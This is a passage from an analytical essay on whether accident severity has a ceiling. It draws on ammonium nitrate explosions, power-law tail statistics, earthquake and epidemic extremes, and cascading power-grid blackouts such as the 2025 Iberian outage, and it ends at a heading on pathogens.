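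Who is nearby explains much of this. A fire usually comes first and draws people in, starting with firefighters. At West, 12 of the 15 dead were emergency responders. At Tianjin, firefighters and police made up 110 of the 165 confirmed dead, according to Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules*. Such tolls depend heavily on how many crews arrive and how close they go. Onlookers also gathered at West, where people parked at the high school to watch, and one of the residents killed was probably watching the fire from outside the flats.

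A fire also gives people time to leave, if anyone realises what is burning. People in West had about 20 minutes. A police officer used that time to clear the park beside the depot, and parts of the park were closer to the explosion than the flats where two residents died. The fire chiefs considered evacuating the area, but neither believed that the fertiliser would explode. When a fertiliser plant caught fire in Bryan, Texas, in 2009, more than 80,000 people left, and the Board's list records no explosion. At Oppau, people had no warning because there was no fire before the explosion.

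The time of day affected the death toll at least as much as the amount of ammonium nitrate did. The explosion at West happened at 7:51 p.m. During the school day, about 665 pupils and 86 staff would have been in the two worst-damaged schools. If one in ten of them had died, the total death toll would have been about 90, six times the actual figure. The blast also knocked over a rail car holding about 91 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which did not explode. If it had, the amount that exploded would have more than quadrupled, but the damaged area would have been only about 2.7 times as large.

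Damage also depends on a building's glass and which way its windows face. The 2024 study by Rigby and colleagues compared two neighbouring buildings in Beirut, nearly two kilometres from the blast. The older one lost much of its glass and the newer one looked almost undamaged, probably because its glass was toughened. On another building, the windows facing the blast broke while those around the corner survived.

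As with chlorine, the size of the stockpile mainly determined how far the danger extended, and the number of people within that distance could easily change the toll by a factor of five or ten.

### The worst case at West and the usual outcome

West also shows how far an outcome can fall below the ceiling. If everything on the site had exploded as efficiently as the part that did, the blast would have been equivalent to about 60 tonnes of TNT, and the 1 psi circle would have had a radius of about 670 metres. During school hours, more than 1,200 people would have been in the three schools and the nursing home inside that circle, not counting anyone at home or at work. The actual explosion killed 15 people. Most people at the edge of such a circle would survive, so 1,200 is far too high as a forecast of deaths, but knowing the inventory alone isn't enough to rule it out.

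Even 15 deaths is high for an ammonium nitrate accident. The seven explosions in the first table are famous because they killed so many people, so their deaths per tonne are a biased sample. The Chemical Safety Board confirmed 32 accidents with fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate between 1916 and 2015, and only 13 of them have a recorded death. Nine were fires with no recorded explosion. One of these, at Independence, Kansas, in 1949, broke out next to a store of between 1,300 and 2,400 tonnes, and the upper figure is nearly as much as the stock in Beirut. The largest store on the list, at Cherokee, Oklahoma, held about 12,700 tonnes, more than four times as much as Beirut. The Board records both a fire and an explosion there in about 1973, but nobody was hurt.

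## What casualty statistics can show about a maximum

An engineer can work out a ceiling on accident severity from a site's contents and surroundings if someone knows what the contents can do, which nobody did at Oppau. Another way to look for a ceiling is to examine the record of past accidents. If accidents of a given kind cannot kill more than a certain number of people, no death toll should exceed that number, and a long enough record should show this. Step 2 of the argument treats industrial records as samples from distributions with ceilings, so it matters whether anyone could confirm from the records alone that the ceilings exist.

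### Plain, truncated and tapered power laws

Statisticians usually describe a heavy tail by the chance that an accident kills more than x people. For a plain power law, this is:

chance of more than x deaths = (a ÷ x)^α

Here a is the smallest toll counted and α is the tail exponent. The chance of exceeding a toll falls as the toll rises but never reaches zero. A toll ten times as high is a tenth as likely to be exceeded if α is 1, a hundredth as likely if α is 2, and about a third as likely if α is 0.5.

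A truncated power law stops at a ceiling, c:

chance of more than x deaths = [(a ÷ x)^α − (a ÷ c)^α] ÷ [1 − (a ÷ c)^α], and zero above c

A tapered power law has no fixed end. It multiplies the plain law by a factor that shrinks quickly once x passes a certain scale, θ:

chance of more than x deaths = (a ÷ x)^α × e^(−(x − a) ÷ θ)

A taper makes enormous accidents extremely unlikely without ruling them out, so only the truncated law has a ceiling in the strict sense.

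The next table applies the formulas to 500 hypothetical accidents that each kill at least 10 people, with α = 1 and with c and θ both set to 10,000.

| Expected number of accidents that kill more than | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Truncated | 49.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tapered | 49.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The three laws are almost the same up to 1,000 deaths. They differ noticeably only where the expected number of accidents is about one or less.

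### When the average is infinite

With α = 1, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people contribute 23 deaths to the average toll. Those that kill between 100 and 1,000 are a tenth as common and ten times as deadly, so they also contribute 23, as does every tenfold range after that. Without a ceiling, the ranges never end and the average is infinite. It is also infinite if α is below 1, because each range contributes more than the one before, but if α is above 1, each contributes less and the average is finite. When the average is infinite, the average observed in a real record keeps climbing as the record grows, because sooner or later a new disaster kills more people than all the earlier ones combined.

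A ceiling makes the average finite. For a truncated power law it is:

average = [α × a ÷ (1 − α)] × [(c ÷ a)^(1 − α) − 1] ÷ [1 − (a ÷ c)^α]

(When α is exactly 1, the formula becomes a × ln(c ÷ a) ÷ (1 − a ÷ c).) For accidents that kill at least 10 people, it gives these averages:

| Tail exponent | Ceiling of 10,000 deaths | Ceiling of 1,000,000 deaths | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
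| 1 | 69 | 115 | infinite |
| 0.62 | 212 | 1,280 | infinite |

An analyst who is confident that α is 1.5 can ignore the ceiling when estimating the average, but if α is 0.62, the average depends mostly on the ceiling.

Exponents estimated from real data are often below 1, where a power law with no ceiling has an infinite average. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted power laws to death tolls from the disaster database EM-DAT. Converted to α, their results are about 0.5 for earthquakes, 0.65 for storms and 0.8 for "miscellaneous accidents", a category separate from industrial and transport accidents. The 1,062 miscellaneous accidents killed an average of 59 people each. If α is 0.8 and there is no ceiling, that average will keep rising as more accidents are recorded. But the margin of error is 0.12, so an exponent slightly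 above 1, which would give a finite average, is still possible.

### How many accidents it would take

Under the plain law in the first table, one accident in 1,000 is expected to kill more than 10,000 people. The chance that none of 500 accidents does so is 0.999^500, or 61 percent. A record of 500 accidents with no toll above 10,000 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether 10,000 is a ceiling.

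More generally, the expected number of accidents above a level c, if there is no ceiling, is n × (a ÷ c)^α, where n is the number on record. When this number reaches 3, the chance of seeing none falls to 5 percent, which is the usual standard for calling a result surprising. So a rough rule is:

accidents needed = 3 × (c ÷ a)^α

| Tail exponent | Ceiling 100 times the smallest accident | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
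|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 50 | 220 | 910 |
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 95,000 | 3,000,000 |

A ceiling is easier to find when the tail is heavier, because more accidents come close to it. Even so, an industry with α = 1 and ten accidents of this kind a year would need 300 years to collect 3,000, and its plants and the towns beside them would change in that time. A gap at the top of the record would show only that the plain power law fails somewhere below c, since a taper could leave the same gap.

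### Tests for truncation

Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006), in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, turned this reasoning into a formal test. They take the worst event on record and calculate how likely it is that nothing worse would have happened if there were no ceiling:

p = e^(−n × (a ÷ worst event)^α)

A small p is evidence against the plain law. For 500 accidents with α = 1, p falls below 5 percent only if the worst accident killed fewer than about 1,670 people. The test would always detect a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, but it would detect a ceiling of 10,000 only about 8 percent of the time, hardly more often than the 5 percent of false alarms when there is no ceiling. These figures also assume that the analyst knows α, but in practice the analyst must estimate it from the same data.

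The test does find limits where data are plentiful. For 1,378 daily changes in Amazon's share price between 1998 and 2003, p was about 0.007. Aban and colleagues suggest that the stock exchange's automatic curbs on trading may be the reason, which would make the limit an engineered one. They estimate the limit at $15.53. But they use the standard method, maximum likelihood, which always sets the estimate equal to the largest value observed so far. If a limit exists, that estimate can't be too high, and it is nearly always too low.

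Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2018), in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, extended the test to lighter tails and tried it on simulated records of 500 events. The test usually detected a ceiling that removed the top 1 or 2.5 percent of the distribution, provided that they used enough of the largest events. The ceiling of 10,000 deaths in the example above is much harder to detect because it removes only the top 0.1 percent. They say that for ceilings that remote, telling a truncated tail from an endless one is "practically impossible".

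In *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World*, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) argue that whether a truncated heavy tail still counts as heavy depends on the length of the record. They consider a limit that moves out as the record grows, and count the events that would be expected to exceed it if it weren't there. They call the truncation soft if this number shrinks towards zero and hard if it grows without bound. Under soft truncation, totals and averages behave as if there were no limit, while under hard truncation they become stable, much as they would for human heights. One of their tests raises the size of each event to a suitable power, then compares the largest result with the sum. The truncation is probably soft if a single disaster dominates the sum, and probably hard if many events are close to the limit. A limit on severity can therefore exist and still make no practical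 difference in a record of only a few hundred accidents.

None of these tests can identify the ceiling of a single plant from a record that pools thousands of plants. At best, the pooled record ends at the ceiling of the most dangerous site. The lower ceilings of the other sites only affect the shape of the tail, as the seating capacities did in the simulated air crashes.

### Ceilings that come from the record-keeping

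A record can also seem to have a ceiling because the largest events are missing. Najjar left the four accidents that killed more than 100 people out of her formula for fires and explosions, so a test of the trimmed sample would probably find a limit near 100 deaths. Beirlant and colleagues describe two similar cases. Diamond processing can miss some of the largest stones, which end up on the waste heap. A river in Belgium overflows when its flow is highest, so the gauge may understate the worst floods.

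Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, looked for signs of such gaps. An analyst can estimate the tail exponent from the largest 50 events, then the largest 100, and so on. For a complete power-law record, the estimates fluctuate at first and then level off. When Zou and colleagues deleted the top 100 values from a simulated sample of 1,000, the estimates changed smoothly and never levelled off. They saw a similar pattern in the follower counts of 76 million users of the social network Google+, so they suspected that some of the most popular accounts were missing. Their method can estimate how many extreme values are absent, but it assumes that the missing values are the largest. That may not hold for industrial accidents, since major disasters are usually the best documented.

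### The largest possible earthquake

Earthquakes provide a better test than industrial accidents because instruments have recorded thousands of them on one scale and physics guarantees a limit to their size. According to *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009), the limit in a region is set by the size of the geological structures that can break there, and is probably well below the absolute limit set by the size of the Earth. The power law for seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's physical size, has an α of about 0.67, so the average moment would be infinite if the law had no upper limit.

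*Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (Corral and Serra, 2019) examines how well the maximum magnitude can be estimated from the worldwide earthquake catalogue, which begins in 1977. By mid-2012 the catalogue contained 7,585 earthquakes above magnitude 5.75, and the largest was the 9.1 off Tohoku, Japan, in 2011. Under a truncated power law, those data were compatible with any maximum from 9.1 to infinity. Another five and a half years without a larger earthquake narrowed the range to between 9.1 and 10.8. Each whole step in magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by about 32, so an earthquake at the top of that range would still have about 350 times the seismic moment of one at the bottom.

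What happens next matters a great deal:

| Largest earthquake from 1977 to 2047 | Ceilings compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 9.1 | 9.1 to 9.5 |
| 9.3 | 9.3 to 10.3 |
| 9.5 | 9.5 to infinity |

The last row is a realistic possibility, since Chile had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960, before the catalogue began. A single earthquake could undo decades of progress in narrowing the range. Corral and Serra are still fairly optimistic, and expect much narrower ranges by the end of the century. An earlier estimate by Zöller put the wait at 200,000 years for one version of the tapered law. Corral and Serra reject that estimate because it assumes that the largest earthquake on record stays the same however many more occur.

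*New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax* shows how misleading a central estimate can be. It derives a median maximum magnitude of 8.7 for the whole world from a catalogue that ended on 18 December 2004. Eight days later, the Sumatra earthquake reached at least 9.0. The paper's upper bound at 84 percent confidence was 10.7, which covered Sumatra, but another method in the same paper put that bound at 8.83.

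Records can show that the largest events are rarer than a power law predicts without showing the maximum possible size. In *Deviation from power law of the global seismic moment distribution* (2015), a law with an exponential taper fits the worldwide earthquake catalogue better than a plain power law. Yet Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, found no sign of truncation among Californian earthquakes. California's faults are finite, so the maximum must lie too far above the recorded sizes to show in the data.

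The search for a maximum has gone best at Groningen in the Netherlands, where gas extraction causes small earthquakes. Beirlant and colleagues used the 200 largest from 2003 to 2015 to estimate a maximum of about magnitude 3.75, and their test rejected a distribution with no maximum. By their figures, roughly two to four of the 200 would have exceeded that magnitude if there had been no maximum, in line with the rule of three. But *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) gives upper bounds for Groningen from 3.98 to 4.50, depending on the method. An earthquake at the higher bound would release six times as much energy as one at the lower, a large difference for anyone deciding how strong local houses need to be.

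Because estimates of the absolute maximum are so unstable, the 2009 paper recommends estimating the largest earthquake likely within a set period instead. That number is also more useful for a building with a planned life of 50 years, but it isn't a ceiling, because it rises with the length of the period.

### Cirillo and Taleb against Corral on epidemics

For epidemics, the dispute is about what to do with a ceiling that everyone accepts. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. For the 25 or so that killed more than 200,000, they estimated an α of about 0.62, which would make the average infinite. As in their work on wars, they capped the toll at the world's population. To do this, they converted each death toll, y, into a new variable, z, that has no upper limit:

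z = a − H × ln[(H − y) ÷ (H − a)]

H is the world's population, which Cirillo and Taleb took as 7.7 billion, and a is again the smallest toll that counts. The conversion barely changes the toll of any epidemic on record. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 139 million. But 3.85 billion deaths would become 5.3 billion, 7.6 billion would become 33 billion, and the death of everyone would become infinity. Because z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit an unbounded heavy tail to it, and they then converted the result back into deaths. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the record itself.

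Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects that nothing in physics or biology supports this particular conversion, and that other choices give very different averages. He kept α at 0.62, assumed a population of 8 billion, and changed only the far end of the tail:

| Assumption about the far end of the tail | Average deaths in epidemics that kill over 200,000 (millions) |
|---|---|
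| Cirillo and Taleb's conversion | 26.5 |
| Three variants of their conversion | 3.9, 11.7 and 20.7 |
| Sharp cut at 8 billion | 18.3 |
| Taper with a scale of 80 million | 2.7 |
| Taper with a scale of 800 million | 6.6 |
| Taper with a scale of 4 billion | 12.5 |
| Taper with a scale of 8 billion | 16.3 |
| Taper with a scale of 16 billion | 21.4 |
| The historical record | 14.0 |

(The first figure differs from Cirillo and Taleb's own 20.1 million partly because Corral applied their conversion to a plain power law, while they had fitted a more flexible one. The formula for a truncated average gives 18.0 million for the sharp cut, close to his simulated 18.3.)

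The conversion gives a higher average than a sharp cut, which is odd because it is supposed to bring the tail smoothly to an end. Corral traces this to the part of the power law above 8 billion, which a sharp cut discards but the conversion moves to just below 8 billion. By his figures, about one in 700 epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would kill over 63 percent of humanity. Nothing in the record supports that figure, and those epidemics account for much of the average.

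He also thinks the world's population is a poor choice of limit, because epidemics seldom spread through everyone they could in principle reach. That would favour a taper with a fairly small scale and a lower average. But the data can't settle the matter, because most of these curves separate only above about a billion deaths, and with 72 epidemics the chance of seeing even one that large is around 1 percent.

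Corral's case is strong, but it slightly understates what the record can show. If α stays at 0.62, a taper with a scale of 80 million gives only about a 2 percent chance that any of 25 large epidemics would be as deadly as the Black Death. So the lowest average in the table looks doubtful, but the rest of the range, from about 4 million to 26 million, remains possible.

Cirillo and Taleb had anticipated part of the objection. Their 2020 paper repeats their point about remote ceilings, that "no model will be able to see the difference", and adds that reasoning about the subject has to come before any fitting. They also randomly changed every death toll by up to 20 percent, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that α stayed below 1. This addresses the concern that chronicles are unreliable, but it doesn't justify their choice of conversion. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020),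 Taleb advises against basing decisions on an expected average or a single estimate when the tail is this heavy. Despite their disagreement, Corral also concludes that calculating the average is pointless and that planners should use other measures of risk.

Researchers disagree more deeply about the power law itself. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found that distributions with lighter tails could fit the same data equally well. One is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Its average is finite even without a ceiling on the death toll. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the average for wars uses the same kind of conversion, so it deserves similar caution.

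### Dragon kings

Extrapolating from smaller accidents can also underestimate how often the largest ones occur. The physicist Didier Sornette calls extreme events "dragon kings" when an additional mechanism makes them larger than the power law for the other events would predict.

*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes one such mechanism in a model where a steady force drags blocks connected by springs across a rough surface. With weak springs, slips of all sizes occur and follow a power law. With stiff springs, the blocks tend to move together, and slips of the entire system become far more common than the frequency of smaller slips would suggest. Someone who had watched only the system with weak springs would have no warning of this.

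*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) tests nuclear accidents by cost and by radiation released, and concludes that the largest are dragon kings. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) has only 15 accidents large enough for its analysis of radiation, and four of these appear to be outliers. For the three most expensive accidents, its test gives p-values of around 0.1, which most statisticians would call weak evidence. Sornette himself, in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), says that there is no single method for diagnosing dragon kings.

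If the diagnosis is right, even a carefully fitted curve based on ordinary reactor faults would underestimate the chance of another Chernobyl or Fukushima. The hazard inventory would still limit the release, because the Surry core could not release more than its 305 petabecquerels of caesium-137, whatever mechanism caused the accident.

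## Blackouts that spread through connected power grids

A power grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so power stations have to generate as much as customers use from one second to the next. The grid therefore has almost no hazard inventory, but one failed line can still leave tens of millions of people without power. How far the failure spreads depends on what the line connects to, so studying grids can show whether a system without a large hazard inventory can still have a limit on how severe its accidents get.

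### How a cascade works

The largest blackouts that storms don't cause are mostly cascades, in which each failure overloads other equipment and brings on the next. A typical cascade goes like this:

1. A line or generator trips, which means that switches disconnect it from the grid. The cause can be lightning, a tree or a deliberate decision. In November 2006 German operators switched off two lines over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass, and within half an hour 15 million people had lost power, according to Hines, O'Hara and colleagues, in *Cascading Failures*.
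2. The electricity immediately shifts to the remaining lines.
3. Some of these now carry more than their limit. Relays, which monitor the current and voltage on each line, disconnect them too.
4. Voltage and frequency start to swing. Frequency is the number of cycles of alternating current per second, and it falls when customers use more than the power stations generate. Generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage.
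5. The area breaks up into electrical islands. An island that can match its generation to its demand stays on, and the others go dark.

Suppose four identical lines supply a city, and each can carry up to 300 megawatts (MW).

| | City uses 880 MW | City uses 920 MW |
|---|---|---|
| All four lines working | 220 MW each | 230 MW each |
| One line trips | 293 MW each, within the limit | 307 MW each, over the limit |
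| A second line trips | – | 460 MW each |
| A third line trips | – | 920 MW on the last line, which trips |
| Power lost | 0 | 920 MW |

An increase of less than 5 percent in demand turns a harmless fault into a total blackout. After the first trip, disconnecting 20 MW of customers fast enough would bring the other three lines back to their limit and keep the remaining 900 MW supplied. This is called load shedding, and grids have automatic systems that do it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation of the 2003 disaster, suggests that load shedding in northeast Ohio might have prevented the overloads that spread the cascade.

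### The sizes of North American blackouts

American utilities have to report any blackout that interrupts 300 MW or 50,000 customers. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of these reports, from 1984 to 2006. They estimated the tail exponent, α, separately for the two big grids that cover most of the continent:

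| Grid | α for power lost | α for customers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Western | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.11 |
| North America, including Texas | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |

The power law fits all of these well except the power lost in the East. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) scaled similar data to allow for growth in demand and population, and found exponents of 1.2 for power and 1.14 for customers. It also found that large blackouts had not become less frequent.

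α is so close to 1 that a modest change in its estimate determines whether the average would be infinite without a ceiling. Carreras and colleagues advise against using average blackout size at all. They also calculate that in the West, blackouts of more than 1,000 MW carry more total risk than medium-sized ones, because as blackouts get larger, their cost rises faster than their frequency falls.

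Hines and colleagues used their fit to estimate a "100-year blackout" for North America of 186,000 MW, three times the power lost in 2003. On the same curve, with α = 1.2, a thousand-year blackout would be nearly seven times larger, or about 1.3 million MW, but average demand in the United States in 2006 was only about 467,000 MW. The plain power law therefore fails somewhere between the hundred-year blackout and the thousand-year one, even if it fits all the data so far.

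### Do grids drift towards their limits?

Carreras, Dobson and Newman favour the explanation that growing demand uses up the spare capacity of lines and generators until a large blackout prompts utilities to upgrade. Demand then uses up the new capacity too, so the grid stays near the point where one failure can set off many others. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and computer models that include it produce blackout sizes similar to real ones.

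On this account, measures that prevent small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely, because operators may start running the grid closer to its limits. The account also implies that past blackouts should affect later ones by prompting upgrades. Carreras and colleagues tested this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 if the values in a series are unrelated to earlier ones and higher if large values tend to follow large values. They found 0.60 to 0.62 for the eastern grid, which is mild evidence of the effect, and 0.46 to 0.53 for the western grid, which is inconclusive.

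*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation. City sizes have a heavy tail, so if a cascade cuts off a part of the grid that contains a city, the size of the blackout depends mainly on the size of the city. If that is right, spare capacity could make blackouts rarer without changing the shape of the tail in the distribution of blackout sizes.

Some other models don't produce a power law. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, describe simulations in which a blackout is either very small or covers a large fraction of the grid, as in the four-line example. They show that the outcome depends on how much overload each line tolerates and on the rules by which overloaded lines fail. A real grid of that kind would have huge blackouts more often than its record of smaller ones suggests, much like Sornette's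 dragon kings.

Heavy tails are common in other countries too. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) collect earlier results that convert to an α of about 0.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 for China. They conclude that nobody has yet fully explained where these power laws come from.

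### Ohio, northern India and Spain

| | Northeastern America, 14 August 2003 | India, 31 July 2012 | Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 50 million | almost 700 million | about 55 million |
| Power lost | 61,800 MW | 48,000 MW | 31,500 MW |
| Speed of spread | 7 minutes | probably minutes at most | under 90 seconds |
| What stopped it | Strong lines, distance, and separation from the rest of the grid | Separation from the western grid; only asynchronous links to the south | Lines to France and Morocco tripped |
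| Time to restore power | Up to 2 days, with rolling cuts in Ontario for over a week | 2 to 8 hours for most of each region | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

The American totals come from *Interim Report* (2003), an early account of the same investigation, and the number of people affected in India comes from DP Tribune's *India Faces up to Its Failing Grid* (2013). For 2025, Digital Substation reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, all the power each country was using. The Indian figure is rough, and presumably includes everyone living in the affected states, whether or not they had electricity that day. Even so, megawatts are a poor guide to the number of people affected, since each megawatt lost in India corresponds to about 18 times as many people as in North America.

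The 2003 blackout began in northeast Ohio, where utilities had not kept trees clear of the lines. Lines there failed for an hour before the cascade accelerated. At 16:05:57 a major line called Sammis-Star tripped, although it had no short circuit. It was carrying so much current at such low voltage that its relay detected the overload as a distant fault. Power for northern Ohio then had to come through Michigan and around Lake Erie, which overloaded lines along that route. Within seven minutes of the Sammis-Star trip, the region had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

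Almost the same thing happened in India on two consecutive days in July 2012. The country's northern grid depended on one main line from the west, between Bina and Gwalior, because many others were out of service. According to India's official Enquiry Committee (2012), some northern utilities were drawing more power than scheduled. At 2:33 a.m. on 30 July, heavy load set off a relay on that line that was meant to respond to faults, and the northern grid collapsed with a load of 36,000 MW. Operators restored it that afternoon. At 1 p.m. the next day, heavy load set off a relay on the same line again, and the eastern and north-eastern grids collapsed along with the northern one. The north had been short of capacity all month, with a peak demand of 41,659 MW and only 38,111 MW to meet it, which fits the idea of a grid running at its limit.

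The cascade in Spain began with too much voltage instead of overloaded lines. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Shortly after noon, operators in Spain and France reconnected lines and cut exports to calm swings in power across the grid. This worked but also raised the voltage.

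*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how the blackout spread. Equipment near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

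The panel found several causes. Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Devices called shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them on by hand. Some generators also disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand.

Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that it raised the voltage further, because the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power. Later analysis found that the blackout would have happened even without load shedding. This engineered cap would have saved the four-line city, but it was designed for a shortage of power and was no use against the Iberian fault.

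In all three cases, automatic devices that protect individual lines and generators helped spread the blackout, but they probably also prevented a great deal of equipment damage that would have made the power cuts much longer.

### The edge of the grid as a ceiling

A blackout can spread from one line to a whole country, but a cascade of the kind described here cannot spread beyond its synchronised grid, in which all the generators turn in step. The boundaries of that grid can be shown on a map. Carreras and colleagues point out that the largest possible blackout is therefore the loss of an entire grid. This has never happened to the eastern or western grid in North America, and they say it is unclear whether such a blackout is merely rare or extremely unlikely.

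At least one proposed measure of blackout risk includes such a limit. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), which concerns local networks, fits a power law truncated at the largest possible blackout. It sets this maximum above the worst blackout on record, on the grounds that the worst possible one has probably not happened yet.

Power grids are therefore a counterexample to the argument's step from "no inventory" to "no ceiling". The exposed population sets the ceiling, much as it does for a chlorine tank. That ceiling may still be too high to be much use, since one failing line in India could affect almost 700 million people.

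Engineers can reduce the size of the largest possible blackout by dividing a grid. Southern India exchanged power with the other regions only through asynchronous links, which carry electricity between grids that aren't synchronized, and its grid kept running during the 2012 blackouts. It still lost power it had been importing from the east and west, and needed automatic load shedding to cope.

The other method is islanding, in which a grid normally runs as one system but an area separates from it during an emergency. Most of New England kept power in 2003 because it ended up in an island with enough generation. In Delhi, three generating units kept running through the first Indian collapse in an island of about 250 MW, and the Enquiry Committee recommended planning such islands in advance to protect essential services.

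An island can also black out after it separates. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an unplanned island that formed after a broken wire, a loss of generation and an overloaded line. Demand there far exceeded generation, and the island collapsed immediately despite load shedding. A planned island would be more likely to keep its power, but only if its generators happened to be running when the disturbance began.

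These two ways of dividing a grid correspond to Kletz's distinction between holding less and adding safeguards. A cascade cannot spread between grids that have no synchronised connection, but an islanding scheme is an engineered cap that works only if its switches open in time. The lines to France did open in time in 2025, and the rest of Europe was barely affected. The largest possible blackout on the European grid is still the same size, though, because the switches might fail next time.

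There are good reasons to connect grids anyway. Suppose three cities each use 1,000 MW and each have five generators of 220 MW:

| | One city alone | Three cities connected |
|---|---|---|
| Generation available | 1,100 MW | 3,300 MW |
| After losing one generator | 880 MW | 3,080 MW |
| Demand | 1,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Result | 120 MW short | 80 MW to spare |
| Largest possible blackout | 1,000 MW | 3,000 MW |

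Connecting power grids makes a common failure inconsequential, but it also triples the worst case. Connections help with recovery too. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, several Spanish regions failed to restart on their own in 2025 and had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Spain also drew power from France and Morocco to restart. Cutting those connections permanently would have reduced the maximum number of people affected, but might have left some of them without power for longer.

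### How many people a blackout kills

A blackout's death toll is separate from its footprint, the number of people it leaves without power. Officials in Spain and Portugal attributed eight deaths to the 2025 blackout. Four involved fires or fumes from candles, heaters and generators that people used during the outage.

Such counts leave out people who died because an ambulance came late or a medical device stopped. To estimate the full toll, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared actual deaths with the number expected without the blackout, which they predicted from 2010 to 2024 data, allowing for temperature, holidays and COVID-19. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95 percent range of 28 to 300. Most were women aged 85 or over. Deaths did not clearly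 increase in Portugal.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* reached a similar estimate using Spain's routine monitoring of deaths. It found 20 fewer deaths than expected on the day of the outage, then 84 and 83 more than expected on the next two days, a net excess of 147. Over a full week, however, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimated excess falls to 72 and could easily be zero. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

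The blackout killed about three people per million affected, roughly as many people in total as the explosion at Tianjin, which devastated one district of one port. The number of people who lose power is therefore a very poor estimate of deaths. It is also a poor predictor of how long the power will be out, since Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between a blackout's size and its duration.

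Other blackouts have been deadlier for their size. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the 2003 blackout to a 122 percent rise in accidental deaths and a 25 percent rise in other deaths. About 1,160 people die in Spain on a normal spring day, so a 25 percent rise would mean 290 extra deaths a day. That is more than three times the excess on either of the two days after the 2025 blackout.

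Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mild weather helped keep the Iberian toll down, and heat or cold can make a power cut more dangerous. But weather is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, notes that the 2003 blackout came on an evening of moderate temperatures, when many people were out and rescuers had to free people from 800 lifts. The Tokyo study found that power cuts had little effect on deaths. Another study, which Konstantinoudis and Riou cite, found an 11 percent rise in deaths over three days after a typhoon cut off power in Tokyo in 2019, but it is hard to separate the effect of the blackout from that of the storm.

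Differences in duration and backup power may explain why Spain had a measurable increase in deaths and Portugal did not. Portugal restored power about four hours sooner, and its care homes may have had better backup power, but nobody has the detailed local data to test either explanation. After the 2025 blackout, the European panel recommended that grid operators keep communications that can run for at least 24 hours without mains power. The edge of the grid limits how many people lose power, but not for how long. In a week-long blackout, many backup batteries would run down and many generators would run out of fuel, so the death toll could be much more than seven times that of a one-day blackout across the same area.

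## Pathogens that multiply after release

A leak is limited by what the tank holds, and a blackout by the extent of its synchronised grid. A contagious pathogen, such as a virus that passes between people, has neither limit because each person who catches it can infect others. The amount that escapes is therefore almost useless for estimating the worst possible outcome.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

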